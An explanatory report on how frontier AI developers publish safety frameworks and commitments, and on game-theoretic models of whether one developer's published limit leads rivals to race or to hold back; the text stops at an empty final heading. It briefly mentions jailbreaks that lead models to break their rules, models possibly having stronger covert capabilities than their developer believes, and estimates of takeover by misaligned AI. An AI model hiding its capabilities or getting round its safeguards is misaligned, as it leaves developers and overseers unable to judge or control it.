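# Safety disclosure as a collective action problem among AI developers

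## What do AI developers publish about safety, and why might publishing alone be costly?

Safety disclosure is AI companies' practice of publishing what they know about the dangers of their models and how they intend to address those dangers. It matters most for frontier developers, the companies building general-purpose models at or near the most capable level available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have published similar safety documents. The disclosures concern severe dangers, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or attack the computers that run a power grid.

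In some of these documents, developers also promise to withhold a model if it proves too dangerous. A developer that alone makes and keeps such a promise may fall behind competitors that promised nothing, so each developer has a reason to wait for another to promise first.

### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its a Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic released the first in September 2023, and sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish their own. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that works on testing AI models, lists twelve companies that had published a framework by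 December 2025.

Most frameworks have the same parts. The developer lists the risks it will look for, most often biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research itself. A few companies include other risks, such as unlawful discrimination at scale (NVIDIA) and child sexual exploitation (Cohere). For each risk, the developer usually sets one or more thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which it says a model needs stronger safeguards. The framework also describes the developer's tests, called evaluations, and its safeguards. Some safeguards stop users from getting dangerous help out of a model, while others protect the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy of it. Last, the developer may state what it will do if the safeguards are not ready in time.

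All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison describe safeguards for released models, but only nine set conditions for halting a release and only eight set conditions for halting development.

Developers also differ in what they do when a model crosses a threshold. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which experts from more than 30 countries advised on, compares their frameworks. Meta will not release a model it rates as high risk, and will stop developing one it rates as critical. NVIDIA requires a detailed assessment and an independent committee's approval at its highest risk score. OpenAI commits in its *Preparedness Framework* not to deploy a model at its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at "Critical" it also requires safeguards during development. Few of these levels include a numerical limit on acceptable risk. Bengio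 and colleagues contrast this with aviation and nuclear power, where such limits are normal.

A system card (or model card) describes how a developer trained a particular model, what tests before release found, and what limitations the developer knows of. The developer issues the card when the model comes out, but writes its framework in advance, for models that may not exist yet. OpenAI, for instance, committed in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to publish its test findings with each frontier release. Without the card, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer followed its framework.

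### The if-then form, in one example

Many of the promises in these frameworks are if-then commitments. If a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before releasing it or developing it further. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains the idea using the example of a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on biological or chemical weapons.

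The "if" is met, roughly, when a malicious person with the model's advice would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In the notes to the piece, "substantial" might mean a chance above 10 percent, and the person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise.

The "then" part has two requirements. First, the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from it. This is hard because users keep finding jailbreaks, which are patterns of dialogue that lead a model to break its own rules. Second, the developer must store the weights so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them, since anyone with the weights can undo the model's training to refuse. A developer that can do neither should not deploy the model or even keep it,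 which in practice means pausing development once the warning signs appear.

No one can directly test whether a model has reached the threshold, because volunteers would have to make and release a real weapon. Researchers can instead run a laboratory trial with a harmless stand-in, which is slow and expensive, or ask the model questions about biology, which is quick and cheap. The questions are easier than the real task, so a model that answers them badly is probably a long way from the threshold, but one that answers them well may or may not have reached it. Because of this uncertainty, a commitment can include a buffer that makes safeguards due when the threshold looks near. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold, and added safeguards as a precaution. An if-then commitment can therefore start to take up a developer's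 time before anyone has shown that its model is dangerous.

The wording of the threshold also differs between companies. In the passages METR collected, OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, asks whether the model would enable someone with only introductory biology experience. Microsoft's "High" level covers meaningful help to a person with a science or engineering education. Two honest developers could test the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold, which makes it hard to tell whether one company has matched another's promise.

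### Evidence, plans and limits

Developers publish evidence about a model's dangers, their plans for future safeguards, and limits on their own conduct. One document can contain all three, but each has different drawbacks for the developer.

System cards are mostly evidence, as are the Risk Reports that Anthropic has committed to publish every three to six months, covering all its public models and some that it uses only internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists as a limitation that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. An admission like that can embarrass a company, and detailed evidence can also help competitors or attackers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) therefore allows the company to redact trade secrets and information that someone could use to cause harm, though the company promises to disclose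 that each redaction exists. Publishing evidence about a model does not by itself stop a developer from releasing that model.

Publishing plans commits a developer a little further. Anthropic keeps a public Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated goals. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks by January 1, 2027 that was at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as complete on October 6, 2026. Such goals take staff and money, and Anthropic concedes that the work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities." But a company can revise a plan. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the policy, notes that Anthropic says falling short would reflect poorly on it but that the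 goals are not hard commitments. OpenAI has been similarly careful about safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls them an aspiration and says the company is still working on the framework for them.

A published limit is a developer's statement that it will not train or release a model unless stated conditions are met. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), for example, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic replaced that policy in 2026 with one that makes some limits depend on what competitors do. A limit may barely affect a developer for years, but it becomes a disadvantage if a model triggers it before the safeguards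 are ready, because the developer must then wait while others continue.

These categories overlap somewhat. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it also commits to either following that description or reporting noteworthy departures from it, so the evidence also acts as a weak limit. Still, the worry about going first is mainly about limits, so showing that system cards are a small burden to publish does not resolve it.

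### The argument in steps

In a collective action problem, each party makes the best choice for itself, but all of them end up worse off than if they had all shown restraint. Suppose the shopkeepers on a street would all like to close on Sundays. If every shop closed, customers would come on other days and nobody would lose much trade. But a shop that closes alone loses its Sunday customers to its neighbors. So every shop opens on Sundays, and all the owners work seven days a week.

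Anthropic uses the same term in its 2026 policy. The company argues that if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others pressed on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." Two years earlier, the Carnegie Endowment piece had similarly warned that rules binding only some developers could put the responsible ones at a disadvantage.

1. Safeguards cost time. Testing, security work and monitoring use staff and computing power that could have gone into a more capable model, and sometimes a release has to wait for them.
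2. A published limit makes that cost binding. Without one, a developer can weigh each delay against the business it would lose. With one, it has to wait.
3. Rivals need not match the limit. They can go on training and selling models while the developer that made the promise holds back.
4. The lead passes to the less careful. The developer that waited loses customers and influence, and the most capable models now come from companies with weaker safeguards.
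5. Each developer sees this coming. It therefore delays publishing, writes in vague terms or attaches conditions, even if all of them would prefer a world in which everyone committed.

The first four steps are factual claims, and any of them could be false. The fifth is a prediction about behavior, which depends on developers believing the first four and preferring general restraint to a race they might win.

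Step 1 has the strongest support. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that new monitoring at OpenAI had a computing overhead of about 20 percent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described new safeguards as guiding the pace of the company's work. But some safeguards also help a developer compete. Strong security for model weights, for example, keeps rivals from stealing them.

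Step 2 has two weaknesses. First, developers have a lot of control over how their own limits apply. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject the recommendation, subject to oversight by a committee of the board. Anthropic can amend its policy with its board's approval. Bengio and colleagues point out that there are no standardized outside audits, so a developer that interpreted its own limit loosely might never have to explain itself. Second, a published limit adds a cost only when the developer would otherwise have gone ahead. If it would have held the dangerous model back anyway, whatever it loses by waiting comes from its caution rather than from disclosing the limit.

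A voluntary framework does not oblige competitors to copy it, so step 3 holds by default. Step 3 fails if a law covers every developer, if the companies reach an agreement, or if rivals adopt similar limits for their own reasons.

Step 4 depends on how far ahead a developer is and what its customers prefer, which the argument leaves out. A month's delay matters much less to a developer that is half a year ahead than to one that is level with its rivals. Customers might also prefer the more careful supplier, which would offset some of the disadvantage of waiting. In the version of its policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

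The late, vague and conditional frameworks in step 5 are what we would expect if the argument is right, but they could have another cause. The science of testing for dangerous capabilities is young, and a developer may write a vague threshold because nobody yet knows how to write a precise one. A vague framework is therefore weak evidence that competition is to blame. Better evidence would be a developer that knew how to write a firmer limit and was willing to keep it, but held off because of what its rivals might do.

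## When does one developer's published limit help its competitors?

When a developer publishes a limit, its competitors learn that it will sometimes stop to put safeguards in place. They can use the delay to pull ahead, or they can slow down too, since they have less need to hurry to keep up. The argument that publishing first puts a developer at a disadvantage assumes that competitors will pull ahead. A simple game with two developers shows when that assumption holds.

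### When a rival exploits the limit

Two developers compete for a prize worth 100, such as the profit from leading the market. Each decides once whether to race or hold back. Holding back means keeping to safety limits even when they cause delay. The loser gets 0, and both get 0 if a catastrophe happens.

If both hold back, each wins half the time and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, so each expects 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 = 45. If only one races, it wins 80 percent of the time, but the risk rises to 30 percent. The racer expects 0.7 × 0.8 × 100 = 56 and the other developer expects 0.7 × 0.2 × 100 = 14. If both race, each again wins half the time, but the risk is 50 percent, so each expects 25. The table shows these payoffs for one developer, and the rival's are symmetric.

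| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 45 | 14 |
| Developer races | 56 | 25 |

Racing yields 11 more than holding back in both columns, so each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both race, and each expects 25 instead of the 45 it could have expected if both had held back. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma, and racing here is what game theorists call defecting.

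Suppose one developer publishes a limit that it will keep whatever its competitors do, and its rival believes it. The rival still expects 56 from racing and only 45 from holding back, so it races. The limit has raised the rival's expected payoff from 25 to 56 and cut the developer's own from 25 to 14. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls the pace of AI development, describes the fear that this could happen on a larger scale. A company that paused alone might waste years of effort and drop out of the leading group without making the world any safer.

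In this game, though, the limit lowers the risk of catastrophe from 50 percent to 30 percent, and the developer that made the promise bears the loss. The limit would fail to reduce the risk only if one racing developer were as dangerous as two. A developer would then face the same danger whether it raced or not, so the danger would not affect its decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this the cancellation effect. In that model, firms can end up deploying as quickly as possible even though they expect to lose money by doing so.

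The dilemma also depends on how much a developer gains by racing alone. If the risks stay the same but a lone racer wins only 60 percent of the time, it expects 42, less than the 45 it would get by holding back. A developer that holds back against a racer expects 28, more than the 25 it would get by racing too, so neither developer has a reason to race. Racing becomes the better choice only when a lone racer wins more than about 64 percent of the time, so the case for exploitation holds only if racing brings a fairly large advantage.

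### When a rival matches the limit

In the next case, a lone racer has the original 80 percent odds, but racing is more dangerous. The risk of catastrophe is now 50 percent if one developer races and 60 percent if both do.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 45 | 10 |
| Developer races | 40 | 20 |

A developer now does best by copying its rival. If the rival holds back, the developer expects 45 from holding back and 40 from racing. If the rival races, the developer expects 20 from racing and 10 from holding back. This is an assurance game, in which each player prefers to cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will. It has two equilibria, meaning pairs of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. In one, both developers hold back. In the other, both race, and each expects less than half as much as if both held back.

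Let *p* be the probability a developer assigns to its rival holding back. Holding back is worth 45*p* + 10(1 − *p*) to the developer, and racing is worth 40*p* + 20(1 − *p*). Holding back is better when 5*p* is greater than 10(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above two thirds. A developer that puts the probability at 60 percent will therefore race, even though it thinks its rival will probably hold back.

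Publishing a limit can help by raising *p*, the probability a developer assigns to its rival holding back. Suppose both developers start at 50 percent. Each expects 27.5 from holding back and 30 from racing, so both race. If one publishes a limit that raises its rival's estimate to 80 percent, the rival expects 38 from holding back and 36 from racing, so it holds back too. Both are then better off, even though no law or agreement protected the developer that published.

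But the rival has to believe the limit. A framework that is vague, or that the company's leaders can easily override, might not move the estimate past two thirds.

Publishing is also risky if the developers disagree about the danger. With these odds of winning, a developer whose rival is holding back should also hold back if it thinks the risk from racing alone is above about 44 percent. If that risk is actually 50 percent but the rival believes it is 30 percent, the rival races, and the developer that published the limit expects a payoff of 10. Sharing evidence of the danger might bring their estimates closer. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, studies players who compete through an activity that could destroy them all, and finds that only the most reckless player determines whether a given level of activity is an equilibrium. A limit that reassures a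 cautious competitor may therefore do little if another competitor thinks the danger is smaller.

The results of more detailed models also depend on the level of risk. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to stop development permanently. When the risk is low relative to the profits from going further, each firm continues regardless of what its rival does. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops.

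If the danger is greater still, a developer may hold back even while its rival races. In the assurance game, this happens when the risk if both race is above 80 percent, because joining the race is then worth less than 10. Fudenberg and Koh found all three cases in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where firms can change speed at any time. When the effective risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint is not. When it is intermediate, both are equilibria, and when it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

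Even the restrained equilibrium in that model helps a competitor somewhat. The trailing firm races until it catches up, while the leader stops at a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle. Once the firms are level, they can pause together. A leader that publishes a limit should therefore expect to lose some of its lead before a competitor pauses too.

### A promise to hold back only if the rival does

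In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer can protect itself by promising to hold back if its rival holds back and to race if its rival races. The rival then gets a payoff of 45 by holding back or 25 by racing. It can no longer get 56 by racing alone, so it holds back.

The rival must believe both halves of this promise. The developer has to hold back when its rival does, even though breaking its word would give it a payoff of 56. It also has to detect a secret race early enough to respond. If it does so with probability *c*, the rival's expected payoff from cheating is 25*c* + 56(1 − *c*), which is more than 45 only if *c* is below about 35 percent. With these payoffs, fairly poor monitoring is enough to deter cheating.

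Slow detection is a bigger problem when a firm can build up a lead in secret. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh consider firms whose internal models stay hidden until deployment. The longer detection takes, the larger the lead a cheating firm can gain before its rival responds. In *Racing to Ruin*, however, they find that faster detection can make a firm more willing to stop first, because its rival will notice quickly, but also more tempted to wait for proof that the rival has stopped. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) similarly argues that an agreement between countries lasts only while each side still has time to answer a secret advance.

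If two developers each promise to do whatever the other does, both can keep their promises by racing as well as by holding back. To get both to hold back, one still has to go first, visibly enough for the other to follow. Anthropic's 2026 policy makes some of its limits depend on competitors, so the company faces these problems of timing and proof.

### Why ordinary incentives may be too weak

Customers, courts and regulators could change the payoffs in these games by penalizing carelessness, as they do in most industries. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, explain why they expected this pressure to be weaker on AI companies.

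Customers reward safety only if they can recognize it. Passengers cannot inspect aviation software, and the buyer of a complex AI model is in much the same position. Waiting to see which products fail is a poor way to learn about catastrophic or irreversible failures. The companies may not know how safe their products are either, because neural networks are hard to interpret and nobody can try every possible input. Developers publish many more test results than in 2019, which helps, although they largely write these reports themselves.

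Liability is weak for a different reason, because a company may not have to pay for all the harm it causes. Much of the harm from AI may fall on people who never bought the product, and some of it may be too widespread to trace to one company. A very large disaster could also cost more than the company or its insurer can pay. Because a company can lose no more than it owns, it has little reason to worry about harm beyond that amount. However, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* suggests that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe deployment even when the risk is existential. For that to work, the company has to face the penalty before the catastrophe, since there may be no one left to sue afterwards.

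AI is hard to regulate because regulators need to understand a technology that changes quickly, and companies can move to countries with looser rules. Askell and colleagues add that a sudden leap in AI capability could give one company such an advantage that neither customers nor courts would have time to react. They compare AI with the drug industry, where getting to market early is also valuable but companies do not generally race to the bottom on safety. They think this is most likely because regulation, liability and customers already make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause.

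Askell and colleagues also concede two points that weaken their case. First, a company that enters later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and some studies find that latecomers often do better. Their analysis covers the more pessimistic cases, in which going first brings at least a moderate advantage. Second, they treat companies as if profit were their only concern, though they don't believe this and warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

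### Five things that make cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues' definition of a collective action problem requires only that defecting benefit each party given what it expects the others to do. An older definition from the political theorist Jon Elster required defecting to benefit each party regardless of what the others do, so it covers only the prisoner's dilemma. The looser definition also covers an assurance game in which the players do not trust each other enough.

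They then name five factors that favor cooperation. Each has a rough equivalent in the two games.

| Factor | Equivalent in the games | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Chance that the rival holds back | Does not affect the choice | Must be above two thirds |
| Shared upside | Payoff if both hold back | 45 | 45 |
| Low exposure | Loss from holding back against a racer | 11 | 10 |
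| Low advantage | Gain from racing against a rival that holds back | 11 | −5 |
| Shared downside | Payoff if both race | 25 | 20 |

OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the paper, gives examples from other industries. Exposure is low when nobody can enter a market without meeting its standard. Electronics makers had to switch to lead-free solder to sell in the European Union, so a maker that complied lost little if another did not. Advantage is low for makers of USB connectors, since a nonstandard connector will not fit most devices. Shared downside helps explain why the American nuclear industry set up and paid for a private regulator after the Three Mile Island accident, which had hurt every company in the industry.

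Publishing a limit mainly affects trust. OpenAI's summary lists public commitments among the ways to build trust, and describes how trust can spiral upward as one party's cooperation encourages another's, or downward when someone stops cooperating. More trust helps in the assurance game, where a developer prefers to hold back if it expects its rival to do the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, it doesn't help until someone reduces the advantage of racing, because a developer that is certain its rival will hold back still gains 11 by racing.

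The factors also interact. The two-thirds threshold is the exposure of 10 divided by the sum of that exposure and the 5 that a developer loses by racing when its rival holds back. If a market standard halved the exposure to 5, a developer would need only an even chance that its rival was holding back. The rival's published limit would then be more likely to lead the developer to hold back too, even if that limit were no firmer than before.

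### The University of Chicago model

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reached a more encouraging result about commitment in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. They model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. A catastrophe hurts every firm, whoever caused it. Each firm chooses once and cannot adjust its choice as the race goes on.

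In equilibrium, each firm has chosen its best split of resources between speed and safety, given the others' choices. Having more firms shifts spending toward speed, even if the industry's total resources stay the same. This raises both the total speed and the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives.

When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them, but they race anyway. A firm that drops out gives up its chance of winning and still suffers if another firm causes a catastrophe. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. They also make it safer when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because firms can increase both speed and safety, but they make it more dangerous when there are more.

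These results depend on how the model represents the race. In Polborn's earlier model, the danger also came from having at least two competitors, but adding more made the players less reckless.

*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a UChicago News article, reports that if one company can convincingly commit to spending more on safety and moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. The researchers say this can sometimes leave all the companies better off. The company that commits gives up some of its chance of winning, but it gains because its rivals are less likely to cause a catastrophe that would hurt it as well.

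The Chicago firms would slow down, while players in the prisoner's dilemma race regardless. This is partly because the firms can choose any speed, while the players have only two choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing raises a developer's payoff by 79 percent if its rival races, but by only 24 percent if its rival holds back. These proportions matter because a higher risk of catastrophe reduces a developer's expected winnings proportionally. The pressure to race is therefore weaker against a cautious rival. It is still enough to make a developer with only two options race, but one that can choose any speed might go a little slower.

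### What makes rivals slow down

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, works out when this happens in a related model. Each lab has a stake, which is the business it keeps if there is no catastrophe. One lab also wins a prize, and finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning it. Suppose all the labs are moving at the same speed and one slows down slightly. Its rivals slow down too if the prize divided by the stake is greater than *N*(*N* − 2), where *N* is the number of labs. If the ratio is smaller, they speed up. The threshold is 0 for two labs, 3 for three and 8 for four.

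When one lab slows down, each rival becomes more likely to win the prize. The rival then has more to lose in a catastrophe, so it has a reason to be careful. But if there are several labs, a little extra speed now also adds more to the rival's chance of winning, so it has a reason to hurry. The reason to be careful is stronger if the prize is large, because most of what the rival could lose then depends on its chance of winning. The reason to hurry is stronger if the rival has a large stake, meaning a business it can rely on whether or not it wins.

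The most important assumption is therefore how much a lab keeps if it loses the race. The Chicago researchers assume that firms see enormous value in being first. If Gan's reasoning carries over, this value leads rivals to match a competitor's restraint. That is a little surprising, since a large prize also makes the race fast to begin with. The catastrophe must also harm all the firms, and each firm's own speed must affect how likely it is. Otherwise a rival could not protect its improved prospects by slowing down.

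Rivals that slow down may do so only slightly. In an example from Gan, three labs each put 50 percent of their computing power into making models more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. These inputs are illustrative, not estimates. If all three labs adopted the pace that is best for them jointly, the risk would fall to 6 percent. If only one does, the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on capabilities to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction they would achieve together. The lone lab may also break its promise, because it would gain by speeding up again.

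In this extreme case, the restrained lab takes 69 months to finish, while its rivals take about 20, even though they have slowed down too. The restrained lab's chance of winning the prize drops from a third to about 1 percent. Under Gan's payoff formula, its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, and each rival's roughly doubles at its expense.

A milder limit looks much better. If the lab cuts its research share only to 10 percent, its payoff stays about the same, because the lower risk of catastrophe makes up for its worse odds of winning the race. Each rival's payoff rises by about 40 percent. On these numbers, a developer could adopt a moderate limit without losing much, even though its competitors would get most of the benefit. But the model leaves out revenue from customers during the race, which a slower lab might lose, and it assumes that labs never change the research share they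 first choose.

Limits on releasing a model may work differently from limits on developing one. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, models two firms that can release a product now or test it first and decide later. An unsafe product can cause a catastrophe, and the firm that released it pays for only part of the harm. Releasing early gives a firm a larger market share. Early release also shows everyone whether the product is safe, and the firm can withdraw the product if it is not.

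They find two forms of the race to the bottom. In the first, early release by both firms is the only equilibrium, much as in the prisoner's dilemma. In the second, early release is one of several equilibria, and each firm releases early because it fears missing out. A believable promise to wait could help in the second form, as it does in the assurance game. That form becomes more common when a firm can learn more from testing than from watching its rival's product in use.

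When testing is less informative, the problem can reverse, with too few firms releasing early because each would like the other to go first and reveal whether the technology is safe. A firm that promises to wait could then make its rival more willing to release, because the rival can no longer count on learning from the other firm's release. But this result depends on being able to withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm, so it would not apply to an irreversible catastrophe.

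### Evidence that would separate the cases

Some statements by company leaders sound like the assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January 2026, in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be preferable but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

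These answers fit the prisoner's dilemma equally well, because in both games each developer prefers joint restraint to a race, by 45 to 25 in one and 45 to 20 in the other. It would be better to ask whether a company would hold back if its rivals were already doing so and nothing obliged it to, though a company might still give the answer that makes it look responsible.

Rivals' behavior when a limit takes effect would be more convincing evidence. If a developer delayed a model because of its published limit, researchers could compare its rivals' release dates, and how they divided computing power between research and safety, with what those rivals had planned. Rivals exploiting the limit would carry on as planned or speed up, while rivals matching it would slow down. A rival that published a similar framework but kept to its old schedule would not have matched the limit.

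The reason for the delay matters too. If a developer pauses because its tests revealed a new danger, its rivals may slow down because they have learned about the danger, rather than because the pressure to race has eased. The clearest case would be a delay caused by something specific to one company, such as late security work, because its rivals would learn that it had stopped without learning anything new about the risk.

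Researchers could also try to measure the payoffs. If developers that fall behind keep most of their customers, exploitation is more likely under Gan's condition, at least when there are three or more labs. If customers quickly move to whichever model is best, developers that fall behind keep less, and rivals have more reason to match a limit. The value of a head start also needs measuring. In Gan's example, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, but Gan chose that figure to produce a given racing speed in the model and did not take it from market data.

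The size of the danger is the hardest part to estimate. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, lets readers enter their own estimates of the risk. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent, and a group of forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent. All are below the 44 percent at which the two-developer game changes from a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. But these figures measure the overall danger, while the game depends on how much *extra* danger one developer creates by racing when its rival does not. The threshold would also be lower if racing brought a smaller advantage. With a 70 percent chance of winning instead of 80, it would be about 36 percent.

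## Does sharing evidence of danger or progress make a race safer?

Besides publishing limits on what they will do, developers publish information, such as how capable an AI model is or what went wrong in testing. A competitor might speed up if it learns that it is closer to the lead than it thought, or slow down if it learns that the technology is more dangerous than it thought. Most of the formal models deal with information about progress. Evidence of danger raises a separate problem, because rivals may not believe it.

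### When teams know how far ahead they are

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. It chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so every precaution lowers a team's score. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

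A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. The variable *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, but regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If one of the *n* teams cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth *se* to it. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous by ε. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*).

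A team that knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals' takes more risks if it is weak, because it seldom wins and so seldom suffers from the danger it adds. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. The leader keeps just enough of its advantage that the second team would not gain by cutting corners to overtake it. When *e* is 1, the leader's safety equals its lead. A leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, because the second team would then have to abandon all its precautions just to draw level.

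| What teams know | Safety level (at most 1) | Chance of disaster, small µ | Chance of disaster, large µ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(*en*) | 1 − µ/(*en*) | 0 |
| Own capability | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − µ*n*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) | (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/((*n* + 1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* for the leader | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ) |

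The large-µ formulas apply from µ = *en* in the first row, *en* − *e* + 1 in the second and *e* in the third.

With two teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 2, the chance of disaster is on average 0 if neither team knows either capability, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if capabilities are public. But public information can raise the risk in a close race and lower it in a lopsided one. Suppose the two capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2. With private information the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75, so the risk is 25 percent. With public information it chooses 0.3, and the risk is 70 percent. If the capabilities are 1.8 and 0.4 instead, public information lowers the risk from 10 percent to zero, because the leader can see that it is far enough ahead to take full precautions and still win.

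In this model, giving teams information about capabilities never makes the race safer than giving them none. But real developers know roughly how good their own models are, so the useful comparison is between keeping that information private and making it public. Either can be safer, depending on the conditions. With two teams, and with enmity (*e*) and the importance of capability (µ) both at 0.5, the risk is 67 percent with public information and 78 percent with private information. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest more sharing when both enmity and the importance of capability are low, and more secrecy when either is higher. They add that secrecy can damage trust and make agreements harder to reach.

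Their result applies only to sharing information about progress, because every team in the model already knows exactly how much danger it creates by cutting precautions. The result is therefore no reason to keep quiet about a newly discovered danger.

### When luck also decides the race

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of this setup but makes the outcome depend partly on luck. Two states compete to build a powerful military technology. A state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. At *m* = 0, each state has a 50 percent chance of winning, whatever the scores. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance and a lead of 0.5 gives 95 percent. In the limit of infinite *m*, the state with the higher score always wins, and with public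 information the states' choices and payoffs match those in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues confirm two of the earlier results. Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as private information, and public information is more dangerous than private information when decisiveness and enmity are both high.

They revise the case for secrecy when enmity is high. In their main example, enmity is 0.9 and capabilities range from 0 to 1.44. Public information is more dangerous than private information above a decisiveness of about 6, but safer below it. As decisiveness falls, luck matters more and a state gains less by cutting precautions. Close rivals that can see each other cut the most when decisiveness is high, so they restore their precautions faster than states that cannot see each other.

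They illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and discovered that the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented some of that race. Also in 1957, however, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, which showed the United States that it was in a close race for space. The United States sped up its program and launched a satellite four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases do not test it.

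Applying the model to AI requires knowing how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low when researchers are still searching for something that works. Developers build most frontier models by extending methods they already have, which suggests that decisiveness is fairly high and that publicity about progress could be dangerous. But decisiveness is difficult to measure, and nobody has shown whether it is high or low for AI.

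In the original model by Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner's safety matters. Another extension by Emery-Xu and colleagues also counts the loser's safety, which fits AI better because several developers release powerful models. They find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. This holds whatever the states know about each other.

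### When developers can respond to each other

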